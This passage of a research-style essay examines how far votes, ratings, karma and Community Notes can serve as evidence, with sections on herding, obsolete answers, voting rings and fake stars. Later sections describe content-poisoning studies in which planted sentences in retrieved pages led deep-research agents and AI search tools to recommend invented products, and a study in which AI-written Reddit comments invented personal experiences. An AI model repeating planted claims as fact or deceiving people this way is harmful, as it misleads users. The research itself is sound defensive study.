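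Both tendencies grew stronger as the number of answers increased. This is a problem for any person or model that uses votes as evidence, because voters may be comparing answers least carefully on popular questions, which attract many answers and produce the highest scores.

The study also found that people were more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it than before. The text hadn't changed, so some voters were probably just agreeing with the asker, and votes and acceptance aren't independent signals. Stack Overflow also used to pin the accepted answer to the top of the page, which must have brought it still more votes.

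### Votes that outlast the answer

An answer that was correct when people voted for it can be wrong by the time a model reads it. Stack Overflow has pointed out that a vote from its first day counts as much as one from today, and that the top answer to a question may have had readers for a decade while a newer one has had them for a few months. Audience size also varies by subject, so a mediocre answer about a popular language can easily outscore an excellent one about an obscure library.

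In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched for answers with comments containing words like "deprecated" or "outdated". They found 52,177, and a manual check of a sample suggested that about three quarters were obsolete. Of the flagged answers, 44 percent were marked as accepted. The team found no case where the asker later moved the mark to another answer.

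The study then examined 669 answers that were definitely obsolete. Only 20.5 percent had been updated, and updates took 119 days on average. In 44.8 percent of cases, though, the comments contained an updated solution.

In 58 percent of the flagged cases, the warning came within a day of posting, so the answer was probably out of date from the start. The true number of obsolete answers can't be estimated from this study, because its method misses those that nobody mentioned were obsolete. In a Stack Overflow survey of 963 users, the most common reply was that they "sometimes" met answers that no longer worked because of updates, and "rarely" met outdated ones that were now dangerous. The second reply isn't very reassuring, because readers are poor at noticing insecure code.

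In 2022 Stack Overflow added an optional sort order called Trending, which gives recent votes more weight, and left the default order unchanged. The company expected Trending to help more with fast-changing languages such as JavaScript than with stable ones such as C (Stack Overflow, 2022). If an answer has no recent votes, Trending uses its ordinary score.

### Badges change what people do

Sites use badges to encourage work they want more of, and this can affect votes directly. Stack Overflow's Civic Duty badge, for example, goes to anyone who votes 300 times. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) found that people voted more often as they approached the threshold for a voting badge, then slowed down sharply once they had it.

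Some people therefore cast extra votes to earn a badge. Those votes may still be thoughtful, and the study did not compare their accuracy with that of other votes. But a sudden run of upvotes doesn't necessarily mean that many people found an answer useful that week. The badge is good evidence only that its owner has voted 300 times.

Badges could also improve the evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest rewarding people who flag or update obsolete answers, work that the present system evidently doesn't encourage.

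### Stars and product tests

Product ratings are a rare case where a crowd's opinion can be compared with laboratory measurements. *Navigating by the Stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared average Amazon user ratings with test scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that buys and tests products, for 1,272 products in 120 categories. The average correlation was 0.18. Of two products in the same category, the one with more stars had the better test score about 57 percent of the time. This is closer to the 50 percent for votes on Java security answers than to the 86 percent for crowds judging news.

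Many of the averages were based on too few ratings to be informative. Expensive products and premium brands also got more stars than their test scores would predict, which suggests that buyers were partly rating the brand.

The *Journal of Consumer Research* published the paper with several critical commentaries. Winer and Fader questioned whether low correlations were surprising or even mattered. Buyers and testers judge different things. A laboratory can measure how well a vacuum cleaner picks up dust, while a buyer may care more that it's quiet and fits in the cupboard. On this view, star ratings are a fair measure of satisfaction and shouldn't be expected to measure anything else.

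That argument supports star ratings but does little to justify the way people use them. De Langhe and colleagues also found that shoppers relied heavily on the average rating when they judged a product's quality. A model could make the same mistake. Stars are reasonable evidence of whether buyers like a car seat, but weak evidence of which car seat protects a child best in a crash.

Star ratings are a flawed measure even of satisfaction, because most people who leave one chose to buy the product and many have seen earlier ratings. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a small experiment in which 66 students rated a music CD without seeing other people's opinions. Their ratings clustered in the middle of the scale, while the same CD's ratings on Amazon were mostly five stars. The experiment used only one CD and can't separate the influence of earlier ratings from the effect of who chose to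 buy it.

### What corrections can recover

The simplest correction is to divide votes by views. In the certificate example, 210 votes from 4,200 readers and 50 votes from 1,000 readers both come to 5 percent.

Sites rarely publish how many people read each comment, but researchers can estimate it. Stoddard recorded votes on Reddit and Hacker News every ten minutes and fitted a model that predicts an article's new votes from its position, age, current score and quality. Quality is the number of votes the article would get if all articles had equal exposure. On data from the song experiment, the method gave a good estimate of how popular each song was among people who saw no download counts. On the two news sites, estimated quality correlated with the actual score at between 0.54 and 0.80, so popularity was a better guide to what readers liked than the song experiment might suggest.

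This result leaves out most of the articles posted to Hacker News during the study. Only 1,500 of about 5,000 reached the main ranking. Hardly anyone saw the others, so neither this method nor any other formula can rate them from readers' opinions.

Dividing by views doesn't remove herding either. Suppose the nine o'clock comment's lead makes each later reader 32 percent more likely to upvote it, the figure from the news site. It would finish with 274 points from 4,200 readers, or 6.5 percent, and look 30 percent better than an equally good comment. To prevent this, a site has to act before people vote. Since 2013 Reddit has let moderators hide comment scores for a set time, and *When Sheep Shop* suggests hiding ratings until there are ten. Burghardt and colleagues would also show the answers in random order at first.

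A confidence bound deals with a different problem, which is that a small number of votes can give a perfect average by luck. Instead of ranking comments by their share of upvotes, a site can rank them by the lowest share that is still plausible given the number of votes. A common choice is the lower end of the 95 percent Wilson interval. For *n* votes, of which a share *p* are upvotes, this is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

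The formula gives a comment with five upvotes and no downvotes 57 percent. A comment with 170 upvotes and 30 downvotes gets 79 percent and ranks higher, although only 85 percent of its votes are upvotes. This is a sensible way to treat a comment with only five votes, but it does little for the ten o'clock comment, which gets 93 percent against 98 for its rival. That gap is much smaller than the gap between 50 and 210 votes, but the early comment still ranks first because the formula treats a lack of votes as uncertainty, even when the cause is a lack of readers. The formula also assumes that people vote independently, which is untrue when there is herding.

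A retrieval-augmented model can discount old votes and avoid comparing raw totals from different threads. It usually can't divide an answer's votes by its views, because a Stack Overflow question's view count covers the whole page and doesn't show how many people reached the third answer.

Even a perfect correction would only show which answer readers would have voted for under fair conditions. Of the two original certificate answers, they might well still prefer the one that switches off the check.

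## How are scores faked, and does it reach AI answers?

People fake scores by voting for their friends, buying votes and running several accounts. Sites catch a lot of this, but nobody knows how much they miss. Manipulation also reaches AI answers, often without any fake votes. A company can post a sentence on a page that AI search tools already read, even from an account with no reputation.

### Six kinds of cheating on Stack Overflow

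For *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021), Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues read 1,697 posts from the forums where users discuss problems with Stack Overflow and its sister sites. Seventy-four posts described cheating, which the team sorted into six types.

| Type | What people do |
|---|---|
| Voting ring | Friends, or one person with several accounts, upvote each other's posts |
| Bounty gaming | An asker offers points as a prize for the best answer, then gives them to a friend or uses the offer to attract upvotes |
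| Revenge voting | Someone downvotes a person's posts because of a grudge |
| Badge hunting | A group votes a question down and its answer up, to earn the badge for a good answer to a bad question |
| Edit gaming | Someone makes pointless edits to other people's posts for 2 points each |
| Closing ring | A group flags someone's posts so that the site will close them |

Voting rings came up most often, but they may not be the most common type. The team found its posts by searching for "voting ring", so other types were less likely to appear.

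A voting ring can fake several signals at once. One member asks a question, another answers it within minutes, and the asker accepts the answer and upvotes it. The page a model reads then shows an accepted answer, a good score and an author with a growing reputation, all from the same two people. One complaint described dozens of accounts, apparently created by students from a single university, that voted for each other's mostly plagiarised answers. A moderator who broke up another ring wrote that it had been supporting "low-quality or incorrect content".

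### Finding the rings

Stack Overflow doesn't publish who voted for whom, so the researchers looked for voting rings in public data from 2018. Among the 21,072 users who had answered one another's questions, they searched for groups whose members interacted only with each other. Their best rule flagged groups that had exchanged at least eight answers, each within 24 hours of the question. With it, they found 37 groups with 111 members.

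To check the results, the team looked at whether Stack Overflow had taken points back from these people. It had for 73 percent of them. The rule also caught 89 percent of the people in the test sample who had lost points. Some lost many points, including one user who lost 940 in a day, the equivalent of 94 upvotes on answers.

This check is imperfect because Stack Overflow also takes points back when a voter closes their own account, which isn't fraud, and someone who kept their points may be honest or may not have been caught. The rule also finds only careless rings, since a group no longer looks isolated if its members answer strangers' questions too.

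A simpler warning sign, an above-average rise in reputation over three months, worked poorly. Only 7 percent of the flagged users who were checked had lost points. Most of the others seemed to have earned their points by being active, so a model shouldn't distrust an author just because their reputation is growing quickly.

### How many votes are fake?

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote in June 2026 that the site revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes every day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026). *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar figure from the company in July. Reddit had about 121 million daily users at the end of 2025, so it revokes roughly one vote a day for every 60 daily users.

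The figure covers only the votes Reddit caught, and without the total number of votes we can't tell what share were fake. An increase could mean more cheating or better detection. Removing the votes doesn't correct the score in copies that search tools have already saved.

Outsiders have used public records to estimate faking on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A GitHub star works like an upvote for a whole project. For *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) searched records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that did almost nothing except star a project, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. They found about six million suspicious stars, with a sharp rise in 2024.

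Most of the projects that received fake GitHub stars were short-lived and contained malware, often disguised as pirated software or game cheats. Some other projects seem to have bought stars to look popular, but the stars attracted real users for less than two months. A model that treats stars as a sign of safety could therefore recommend projects that contain malware. Fake votes weaken a score as evidence most when someone stands to gain from buying them.

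### Why cheap accounts weaken a reputation

A reputation discourages cheating only if the cheater can't easily replace it. Suppose an established seller earns $100 a month more than a newcomer and could make $500 by cheating this month's buyers. If the seller had to keep the damaged name for years, the lost earnings would exceed the $500. But if a new name is free and takes two months to build up, the seller loses only $200 and comes out $300 ahead.

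*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to show that when people can change names freely, a community can't do much better than to treat newcomers badly until they have proved themselves. This discourages people from starting again under a new name, but it also penalises honest newcomers. An entry fee would help, although it would keep some honest people out.

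Karma thresholds and Stack Overflow's points requirement for voting are barriers of this kind, but the site's free votes make a new account more useful to a cheat. Accounts that are easy to create cause a second problem, because one person with ten accounts can look like ten satisfied readers.

People can avoid the wait by using an account that already has a history. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that publishes paid promotion on Chinese websites. On Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, it found 250 accounts with old registrations that had first posted in 2024 or later, and 69 that had resumed posting after at least a year of silence. An account's age is therefore weak evidence that its owner is a long-standing member.

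An account's posting history would tell a reader more than its score, but Reddit now lets users hide their history. PPC Land reports that moderators have seen bot farms use this setting to avoid detection.

### Invented people with real votes

Sometimes the votes are all genuine but the author is fake. In April 2025, moderators of r/changemyview, a subreddit where people ask others to argue them out of an opinion, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been posting AI-written comments there. Some comments claimed personal experiences that the AI had made up, and the members who replied didn't know they were talking to software.

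Members gave the comments upvotes and more than 100 "deltas", which people on this subreddit award to replies that change their view. Software that looks for fake votes would find nothing wrong, since real people had read the comments and liked them.

A delta is evidence that a comment was persuasive, not that it was accurate. The software developer Willison quotes the planned instructions to the AI, which prohibited lying about facts and real events but allowed any other persuasive strategy. The factual claims may therefore have been mostly right. The invented experiences are a bigger problem for anyone using the subreddit as a source, because first-hand experience is one of the main things a forum offers.

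The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the subreddit's rules. The moderators replied that there was no need to experiment on people who hadn't consented. The university at first defended the project and called the risks minimal.

### Peptide sellers on a biohacking forum

OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have deals to use Reddit's content. *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (Bloomberg, 2026) describes brands posting disguised advertising there in the hope that chatbots will mention them. In late May 2026, this led the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, to ban new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Companies sell many peptides without official approval. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) quotes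 the moderators as saying that companies were using the subreddit to influence AI search engines.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes one suspicious thread. Someone asked for advice about their cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app for tracking peptide doses. After people replied, the writer added a link to the app, supposedly because readers kept asking for it. A moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments. A model could treat all those replies as a sign of a community's interest in the app.

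The case shows that companies consider this worth trying. Neither article measured whether any chatbot changed its answers as a result.

### Thirteen words in a search result

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech tested this directly in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many web searches and write a report from what they find. The team gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as local restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel an internet contract.

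Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages the agents retrieved contained user-generated content, which members of the public can post or edit. More than half of these pages were on Reddit. The same pages often came up for differently worded questions, so a comment on one popular thread could influence many reports.

The researchers ran the attack in a sandbox, without posting anything on the real web. Their program sat between the agent and the search engine. When a chosen page appeared in the results, the program added about 13 words to the short extract the agent saw. For example, it added a recommendation for an invented Mexican restaurant to a Reddit result about food in Austin. One agent then described the restaurant as "highly recommended" and linked to the thread.

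| Agent | Chosen page appeared | Report named the invented product, if the page appeared | Report named it, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The added words had no upvotes and no author with karma, but they were in a thread that the search engine had already placed among its results. Fake upvotes could help a real attacker by moving a comment up the page, but the attack worked without them. In another test, the researchers put a longer passage at the end of full Reddit threads. It made up at most 4 percent of the text the agents retrieved, yet when the page appeared, 30 to 53 percent of the reports named the product.

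These rates probably overstate the danger on the real web. The main test assumed that the search engine would include the planted words in its extract and that no moderator would delete them first. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and today's models may be harder to fool.

The subject also mattered. When the page appeared, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45 to 100 percent of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in 0 to 30 percent. Perhaps even this model was more cautious about unknown investments. In a later test with 460 questions about supplements, one of the agents named a nonexistent compound in 10 percent of its reports.

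The team couldn't test OpenAI's and Google's own research agents without posting false information online, so it counted their citations instead. Google's agent cited user-generated pages 12 percent of the time, while OpenAI's did so only 3 times in 748 citations. Products evidently differ a lot in how exposed they are to false posts.

### Made-up topics on the real web

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published posts about harmless topics on the real web. One topic in the main test was a concept they had made up, so any distinctive detail an AI tool repeated about it must have come from their posts. They used ordinary accounts, bought no votes and posted on sites that AI search tools often cite.

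Within seven days, eight of the ten tools tested, including ChatGPT, Google AI and Perplexity, had cited the posts about the made-up concept. After a tool first cited the posts, 63 percent of its answers cited them and 32 percent repeated a distinctive detail.

A second topic was a better test because it was a matter of opinion that people had already discussed online, so the tools had other pages to cite. Only three tools cited the posts on it. After the first citation, 19 percent of their answers cited the posts and 3.5 percent repeated a detail from them. Existing discussion seems to offer some protection, although the topics also differed in other ways. A new product or an obscure illness would have less of this discussion.

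The researchers deleted their posts after 11 days, but some tools were still citing them when the measurements ended four days later. So even if moderators remove a false post quickly, it may still appear in AI answers.

The team also paid a marketing company $14 to promote another invented topic. Within half an hour, the company published 13 posts on five Chinese sites, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. Within another hour, the AI tool Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated details from it. This kind of promotion can therefore work for as little as $14, though a single purchase can't show how often it does.

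Reddit's karma requirements and strict deletion made it one of the harder sites for a new account to post on, while 15 of the 22 sites tested had low or medium barriers. Google AI and Grok cited Reddit more than any other source, but it wasn't among the nine sites used in the main experiment.

### A network with almost no readers

Tang and colleagues studied a commercial network that does the same thing. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a marketing firm, then found related accounts by searching for the firm's other clients. The 1,985 accounts they analysed had published about 466,000 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. Many were lists of the "best" products, written to match questions that buyers ask.

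The typical account on Bilibili had nine followers. The articles weren't popular with people, but AI tools still found them. The researchers asked nine tools the questions that the articles seemed designed to answer, and traced between 4.5 and 20 percent of the cited pages to the network. The lower figure counts only pages by accounts they had identified, while the higher one includes any page that names the client, even if an independent journalist wrote it. Both figures apply only to questions the network targets, not to AI search in general.

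We know less about how much the articles change what the tools recommend. In a larger set of questions, the tools named the network's clients in 52 percent of answers, compared with 68 percent for leading brands in the same categories. Some of those clients would have been known without the articles, and clients with more paid articles were not named more often.

### What platforms and AI companies can do

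Stack Overflow runs a daily check that cancels votes when one person has voted on many of another's posts within a short time. Reddit looks for suspicious signs when someone creates an account. It also uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour and asks accounts that seem automated for verification (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*). Reddit says people's exposure to spam has fallen by 20 percent in a year. According to PPC Land, it removes 100,000 automated accounts a day.

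A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that marketing aimed at chatbots can backfire when users notice it isn't authentic. That may well be true of human readers, who can downvote a post or complain about it. But those reactions help an AI search tool only if it retrieves them, and in the Cornell test a short extract was enough to influence the report.

Better detection of fake votes won't stop planted recommendations that have no votes. Moderators can't easily remove them by hand either. Zhang told 404 Media that real people also recommend restaurants, and a moderator can hardly ban that.

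AI companies could block sites with user-generated content, but this would remove honest first-hand advice along with the advertising. When Zhang and colleagues blocked such sites in Co-STORM, the average quality grade of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. However, a language model gave these grades, and the researchers think they mostly reflect how well the agent writes, so they may not reflect the loss of first-hand advice.

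They also tried filters that look for unnatural text. The planted sentences read more smoothly than real posts, so such a filter would tend to discard the real posts instead. Having a language model check every user-generated extract would increase model calls by 7 to 11 percent, but the team does not report how many planted sentences this would catch.

Checking the finished report didn't work either. Manipulated reports were very similar to clean reports on the same question, as you would expect when only a sentence or two has changed. An AI company also wouldn't have the clean version for comparison.

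The behaviour of a group of accounts reveals more than any one post. In the Chinese network, Tang and colleagues measured how often accounts promoted the same client in the same week. In 62 percent of the weeks when an account promoted the typical smaller client on Bilibili, another account did too, compared with 29 percent expected by chance. A platform can look for this pattern across all its accounts, but a model can't detect it from a single retrieved article.

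## Does a score mean the same thing in different communities?

The same score can mean different things in different communities, even if nobody cheats. A score of 50 can come from 50 newcomers who enjoyed a joke on one site, and from six long-standing members who want to see more comments like the one they upvoted on another. Sites differ in what they tell members a vote is for, who may vote, how much each vote counts and which numbers readers see. A few systems replace the simple count with a measure closer to a test of quality, such as agreement between people who usually disagree. These systems can work better than upvotes, but only for certain kinds of content.

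### Four sets of voting rules

Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, comes closest to asking voters about accuracy. *Why vote*, a help page for Stack Overflow's workplace product, says that voting moves good content to the top and incorrect content to the bottom. Hacker News' *FAQ* instead asks people to vote for stories they personally find intellectually interesting, and an interesting story may well be false.

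| Site | What an upvote is for | Who may vote | Points per vote | What readers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Good content, while incorrect content should sink | People with 15 points (125 to downvote) on established sites, plus newcomers with free votes on Stack Overflow | 1 | Upvotes minus downvotes, with separate totals for people who have 1,000 points |
| Hacker News | Stories that are intellectually interesting | Anyone with an account, but downvoting comments takes karma | 1, unless anti-abuse software drops the vote | Points on stories, none on comments |
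| Reddit | Whatever the community finds valuable | Anyone with an account | 1 | An approximate score |
| LessWrong | Things you want to see more of | Anyone with an account | 1 to 16 | A karma total, and a separate agreement total on comments |

The points that Stack Exchange requires to upvote don't have to come from the same subject. Someone with 200 points on one of its sites gets a bonus of 100 on each of the others, which is enough for a person who earned their points on the cooking site to upvote answers about encryption.

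Hacker News doesn't let users downvote stories, so a story's score can't show how many readers thought it was wrong. Paul Graham, who founded the site, argues in *What I've Learned from Hacker News* that on a site where users vote, the links that are easiest to judge will take over unless someone prevents it. He calls this the Fluff Principle. People upvote a rant with a rousing title without reading it, but they don't vote on a long article until they finish it. Hacker News bans the most common kinds of fluff, but a careful article probably still starts at a disadvantage.

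A model that reads a Hacker News discussion sees the order of the comments but not their scores. That order depends on votes, but also on the comments' age, complaints from users, anti-abuse software and decisions by moderators. According to the site, votes and age alone don't determine an item's rank.

Reddit slightly alters the comment scores it shows so that people who buy votes can't easily check whether they got what they paid for. According to *Reddit upvote downvote scoring system recalculation* (2016), Reddit's older rules could lower a score so much that a post seemed to be under attack from downvoters. Reddit then recalculated its scores and kept only a small distortion. A model shouldn't read anything into a gap of one or two points, and a page saved before the change may show a different score for the same votes.

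### Heavier votes and a second scale on LessWrong

LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, gives more weight to votes from people with more karma. According to a page that jimrandomh and others wrote for the site, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from someone with 1,000 karma. Members can also hold the button down to cast a strong vote, which is worth 1 point from a newcomer, 9 from someone with 10,000 karma and 16 from someone with 500,000.

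A LessWrong score of 50 could come from ordinary votes by 50 newcomers, or from strong votes by five people with 10,000 karma and one person with 500.

Supporters of this system argue that experienced members have better judgement and are less likely to be trolls or fake accounts. It does make fake accounts less useful, since someone who creates ten of them can add only 10 points, barely more than one established member. But people earn karma by pleasing existing members and can then use it to reward others who share their views. *Revisiting the karma system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (which took its voting system from LessWrong), warns that this encourages groupthink.

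Scores rise over time, according to the same post. As members gain karma, their votes count for more, so a new post can score higher than an old one that just as many people liked. The post's author had written fewer than a dozen full posts and already had strong votes worth 5 points. Scores from different years may therefore not be comparable, even within one community.

LessWrong members can vote on whether they agree with a comment separately from giving it karma. If a comment has 40 karma and an agreement total of −15, members were glad to read it but mostly think it is wrong. On a site with only one kind of vote, the same comment might have scored 25, or 5, and a model couldn't tell from that score that members valued the comment but disagreed with it.

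LessWrong's agreement total is closer to a judgement of truth than anything on the other three sites. When the site introduced it, some members objected that people would vote to show which side they were on, without checking the claim. A comment also gets only one total, even if it makes four claims. Strong votes count for more here too, so a total of 8 may reflect eight newcomers or one person with 5,000 karma. It is unclear how much better this total tracks accuracy than ordinary karma does.

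### What different subreddits reward

All subreddits use the same voting buttons, but their members reward different things. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) examined highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits and listed the qualities that each community seemed to value. In 2016, only three qualities were common to at least 60 of the subreddits: being funny, relatable and concise. By 2022, only the first two were. Accuracy was not among these shared qualities in either year. Popular comments may still be accurate, but popularity is weak evidence of accuracy if readers mostly vote for jokes.

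Popular comments may share qualities that didn't earn them their votes. To look for cause and effect, *The Language of Approval* (2025) used statistical methods that compare similar posts from 100 subreddits. It found that a post's wording affects how well a community receives it, and that there is a persistent gap between what communities ask for in their written rules and what their members reward. A model therefore can't tell what an upvote means in a subreddit from its rules alone.

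Some communities are also more generous than others. According to *ValueScope* (2024), members of subreddits about gender strongly reward comments that fit the group's values, while members of political subreddits are more sparing with approval. Members of political subreddits also approve less of comments with a more casual tone. The same thoughtful, chatty comment could therefore score differently in the two kinds of subreddit, even if readers found it equally convincing.

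Earlier researchers tried to predict which comments would get the most karma. *Talking to the crowd* (2015) found that using a comment's vocabulary, mood and fit with the community's style improved the predictions for some subreddits and worsened them for others. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) observed that communities with similar written standards can still attract people with different interests, and that moderators run some more strictly than others.

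Moderation matters because it changes which answers voters choose from. On r/AskHistorians, for example, moderators delete answers that don't meet the subreddit's standards. This may be one reason why the history experts in the study by Xu and colleagues agreed with Reddit's voters so often, although the study covered too few answers to show this. The explanation would be worth testing because a model can usually tell which subreddit a comment comes from and could take its moderation into account.

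### A score of 50 in a small forum and a large one

Suppose a beekeeping forum has 5,000 members and a general gardening forum has 5 million. On each forum, a comment recommending a treatment for mites in beehives has a score of 50. Every vote counts as one point.

Suppose two comments each get 50 upvotes and no downvotes, one on a beekeeping forum with 5,000 members and the other on a gardening forum with 5 million. The votes equal 1 percent of the beekeeping forum's membership and 0.001 percent of the gardening forum's, but this thousandfold difference surely overstates the gap in popularity, because most members of the gardening forum never opened the thread. If 400 people read the beekeeping comment and 20,000 read the gardening comment, the shares of readers who upvoted are 12.5 percent and 0.25 percent, so the beekeeping comment got 50 times as many votes per reader.

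A community's member count is a poor measure of its audience. Social Media Today reports that Reddit has replaced its public member counts with weekly numbers of visitors and contributions, partly because people can usually post in a community without joining it. The weekly numbers still cover the whole community, so they don't show how many people read a particular comment.

Downvotes make the comparison harder because comments with the same score can have different approval rates. The beekeepers' 50 points might be 60 upvotes and 10 downvotes, which is 86 percent approval. The gardeners' 50 might be 550 upvotes and 500 downvotes, a controversial comment with 52 percent approval.

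The usual remedy is to replace the score with a rank. Suppose a comment with 50 points outscores 99 percent of comments of the same age on the beekeeping forum and 70 percent on the gardening forum. A model could then compare 99 with 70. This corrects for differences in audience size, in how generous voters are and, on a site like LessWrong, in how much each vote counts. Ranking an answer only against others in its own thread also removes the advantage of a popular subject.

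Ranking comments by percentile within a community doesn't change why people voted for them. A comment at the 99th percentile of a subreddit where people love jokes is probably very funny. On a forum for people who distrust vaccines, the top comments will probably be wrong about vaccines. Someone has to check a sample of a community's highly ranked comments to find out how much weight a high rank there deserves as evidence.

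Ranking answers within a thread has further problems. If a thread has three answers and all are wrong, one will still rank first, and an early answer keeps the advantage of its position. The 900-vote advice to switch off the certificate check would rank first in its thread under any of these methods.

Ranks can even make cheating more worthwhile. If a mite-treatment company bought 50 votes for its comment, the comment would reach the 99th percentile among the beekeepers but only the 70th among the gardeners. If a model used only ranks, the company would get more for its money in the small beekeeping forum, where a genuine score of 50 would be better evidence than in the gardeners' forum.

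### How Community Notes looks for agreement across a divide

Community Notes, the system X uses to add context to misleading posts, treats votes differently by discounting support that comes from only one side of an argument. Volunteers write short notes, other volunteers rate them, and an algorithm decides which notes everyone can see. Meta and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, explain how it works. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The algorithm models the rating that person *u* gives note *n* as

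predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- *i*ᵤ, the rater term, shows how generous this person is compared with other raters.
- *i*ₙ, the note term, shows how helpful the note is after allowing for everything else.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the person and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. If both are positive or both are negative, their product raises the predicted rating. If they have opposite signs, it lowers it.

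The software works out all the values together by finding those that best reproduce the existing ratings. It is given no data on anyone's politics. A note can appear publicly if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

As an invented example, suppose *μ* is 0.4 and ten equally generous people (*i*ᵤ = 0) rate two notes. Nine of the people have a viewpoint of 0.7 and one has a viewpoint of −0.7.

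| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note term (*i*ₙ) | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Viewpoint (*f*ₙ) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Predicted rating from each of the nine | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Predicted rating from the tenth person | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Simple average | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Published? | No | Yes |

Note A has a slightly higher average because most raters share its viewpoint. The algorithm attributes that support to the shared viewpoint and rejects the note. A forum that ranked the notes by average rating would put Note A first.

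### Why most notes never appear

The algorithm also keeps its estimates small until it has enough ratings to justify larger ones. When it fits the values, it minimises the squared errors in its predictions plus a penalty on the size of each value. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the penalty as 0.15 times the square of *μ*, *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ, and 0.03 times the square of the viewpoint values. For the note term, this has about the same effect as adding nine imaginary ratings with no sign of helpfulness:

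*i*ₙ = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

Here *k* is the number of ratings, and *r* is the average amount of each rating that the other terms don't explain. A note with an *r* of 0.5 gets a note term of only 0.26 after ten ratings. If later ratings keep *r* at 0.5, the note term passes 0.40 at the 36th rating.

Requiring a minimum number of ratings keeps X from publishing a note just because a few friends liked it, but many good notes never get enough ratings. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that had passed every other core check and were waiting for more ratings. About a third of them would have passed if they had received more ratings like those they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 44 percent received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

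X published about 11 percent of the notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 10, 2025 and August 30, 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). For the period up to January 2025, Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours, by which time most people who would see a post had probably seen it. They also cite a study in which 74 percent of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it.

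Laprevotte proposes publishing a note, with some extra safeguards, once its ratings are at least as strong on eight measures as those of five notes that X has already published. On the same data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes. X sometimes asks randomly selected users to rate notes, and 86 percent of their ratings of the extra notes were "helpful", against 91 percent for the notes X published. X's strict threshold therefore has some benefit, but it holds back many notes that most people would find useful.

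### Are the published notes accurate?

The note term measures whether people with different views find a note helpful, not whether it's true. Still, the published notes seem mostly accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, medical professionals judged 97 percent entirely accurate. Laprevotte gives the figure as 98 percent. The result covers only one subject, on which volunteers can cite a great deal of published research.

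Another test is whether notes appear on inaccurate posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) studied 19,042 posts that people had asked Grok, X's AI model, to check. X displayed a note on 7.0 percent of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6 percent of those it judged accurate, a likelihood ratio of about 4.4. The ratio for the accepted mark on Java security answers was 1.02, so a displayed note seems to be far better evidence than an accepted mark.

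Grok's verdicts aren't a perfect standard. Not all the notes displayed on "accurate" posts were mistakes, since 37 percent of them dealt with framing, missing context or minor details and didn't dispute the main claim. A missing note is much less informative than a displayed one. X displayed no note on 93.0 percent of the inaccurate posts and 98.4 percent of the accurate ones, so a model should hardly trust a post more because it has no note.

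AI systems now write many of the notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that one AI writer produced 52 percent of all published notes in June 2026. It drafts them with versions of Grok, and people then rate them in the usual way. 42 percent of posts with a published note had notes only from AI. A model that retrieves such a note is reading another model's research, which the human raters who approved the note may not have repeated. If the *Fact-check?* sample includes notes of this kind, some of the agreement between notes and verdicts may also arise because Grok produced both.

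Human note writers rely on other people's research too, and a crowd can only recognise a well-sourced note if somebody has published a good source. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites a count in which 55 percent of the links in notes went to news sites and only 1.2 percent went directly to fact-checking sites.

### Manipulating Community Notes

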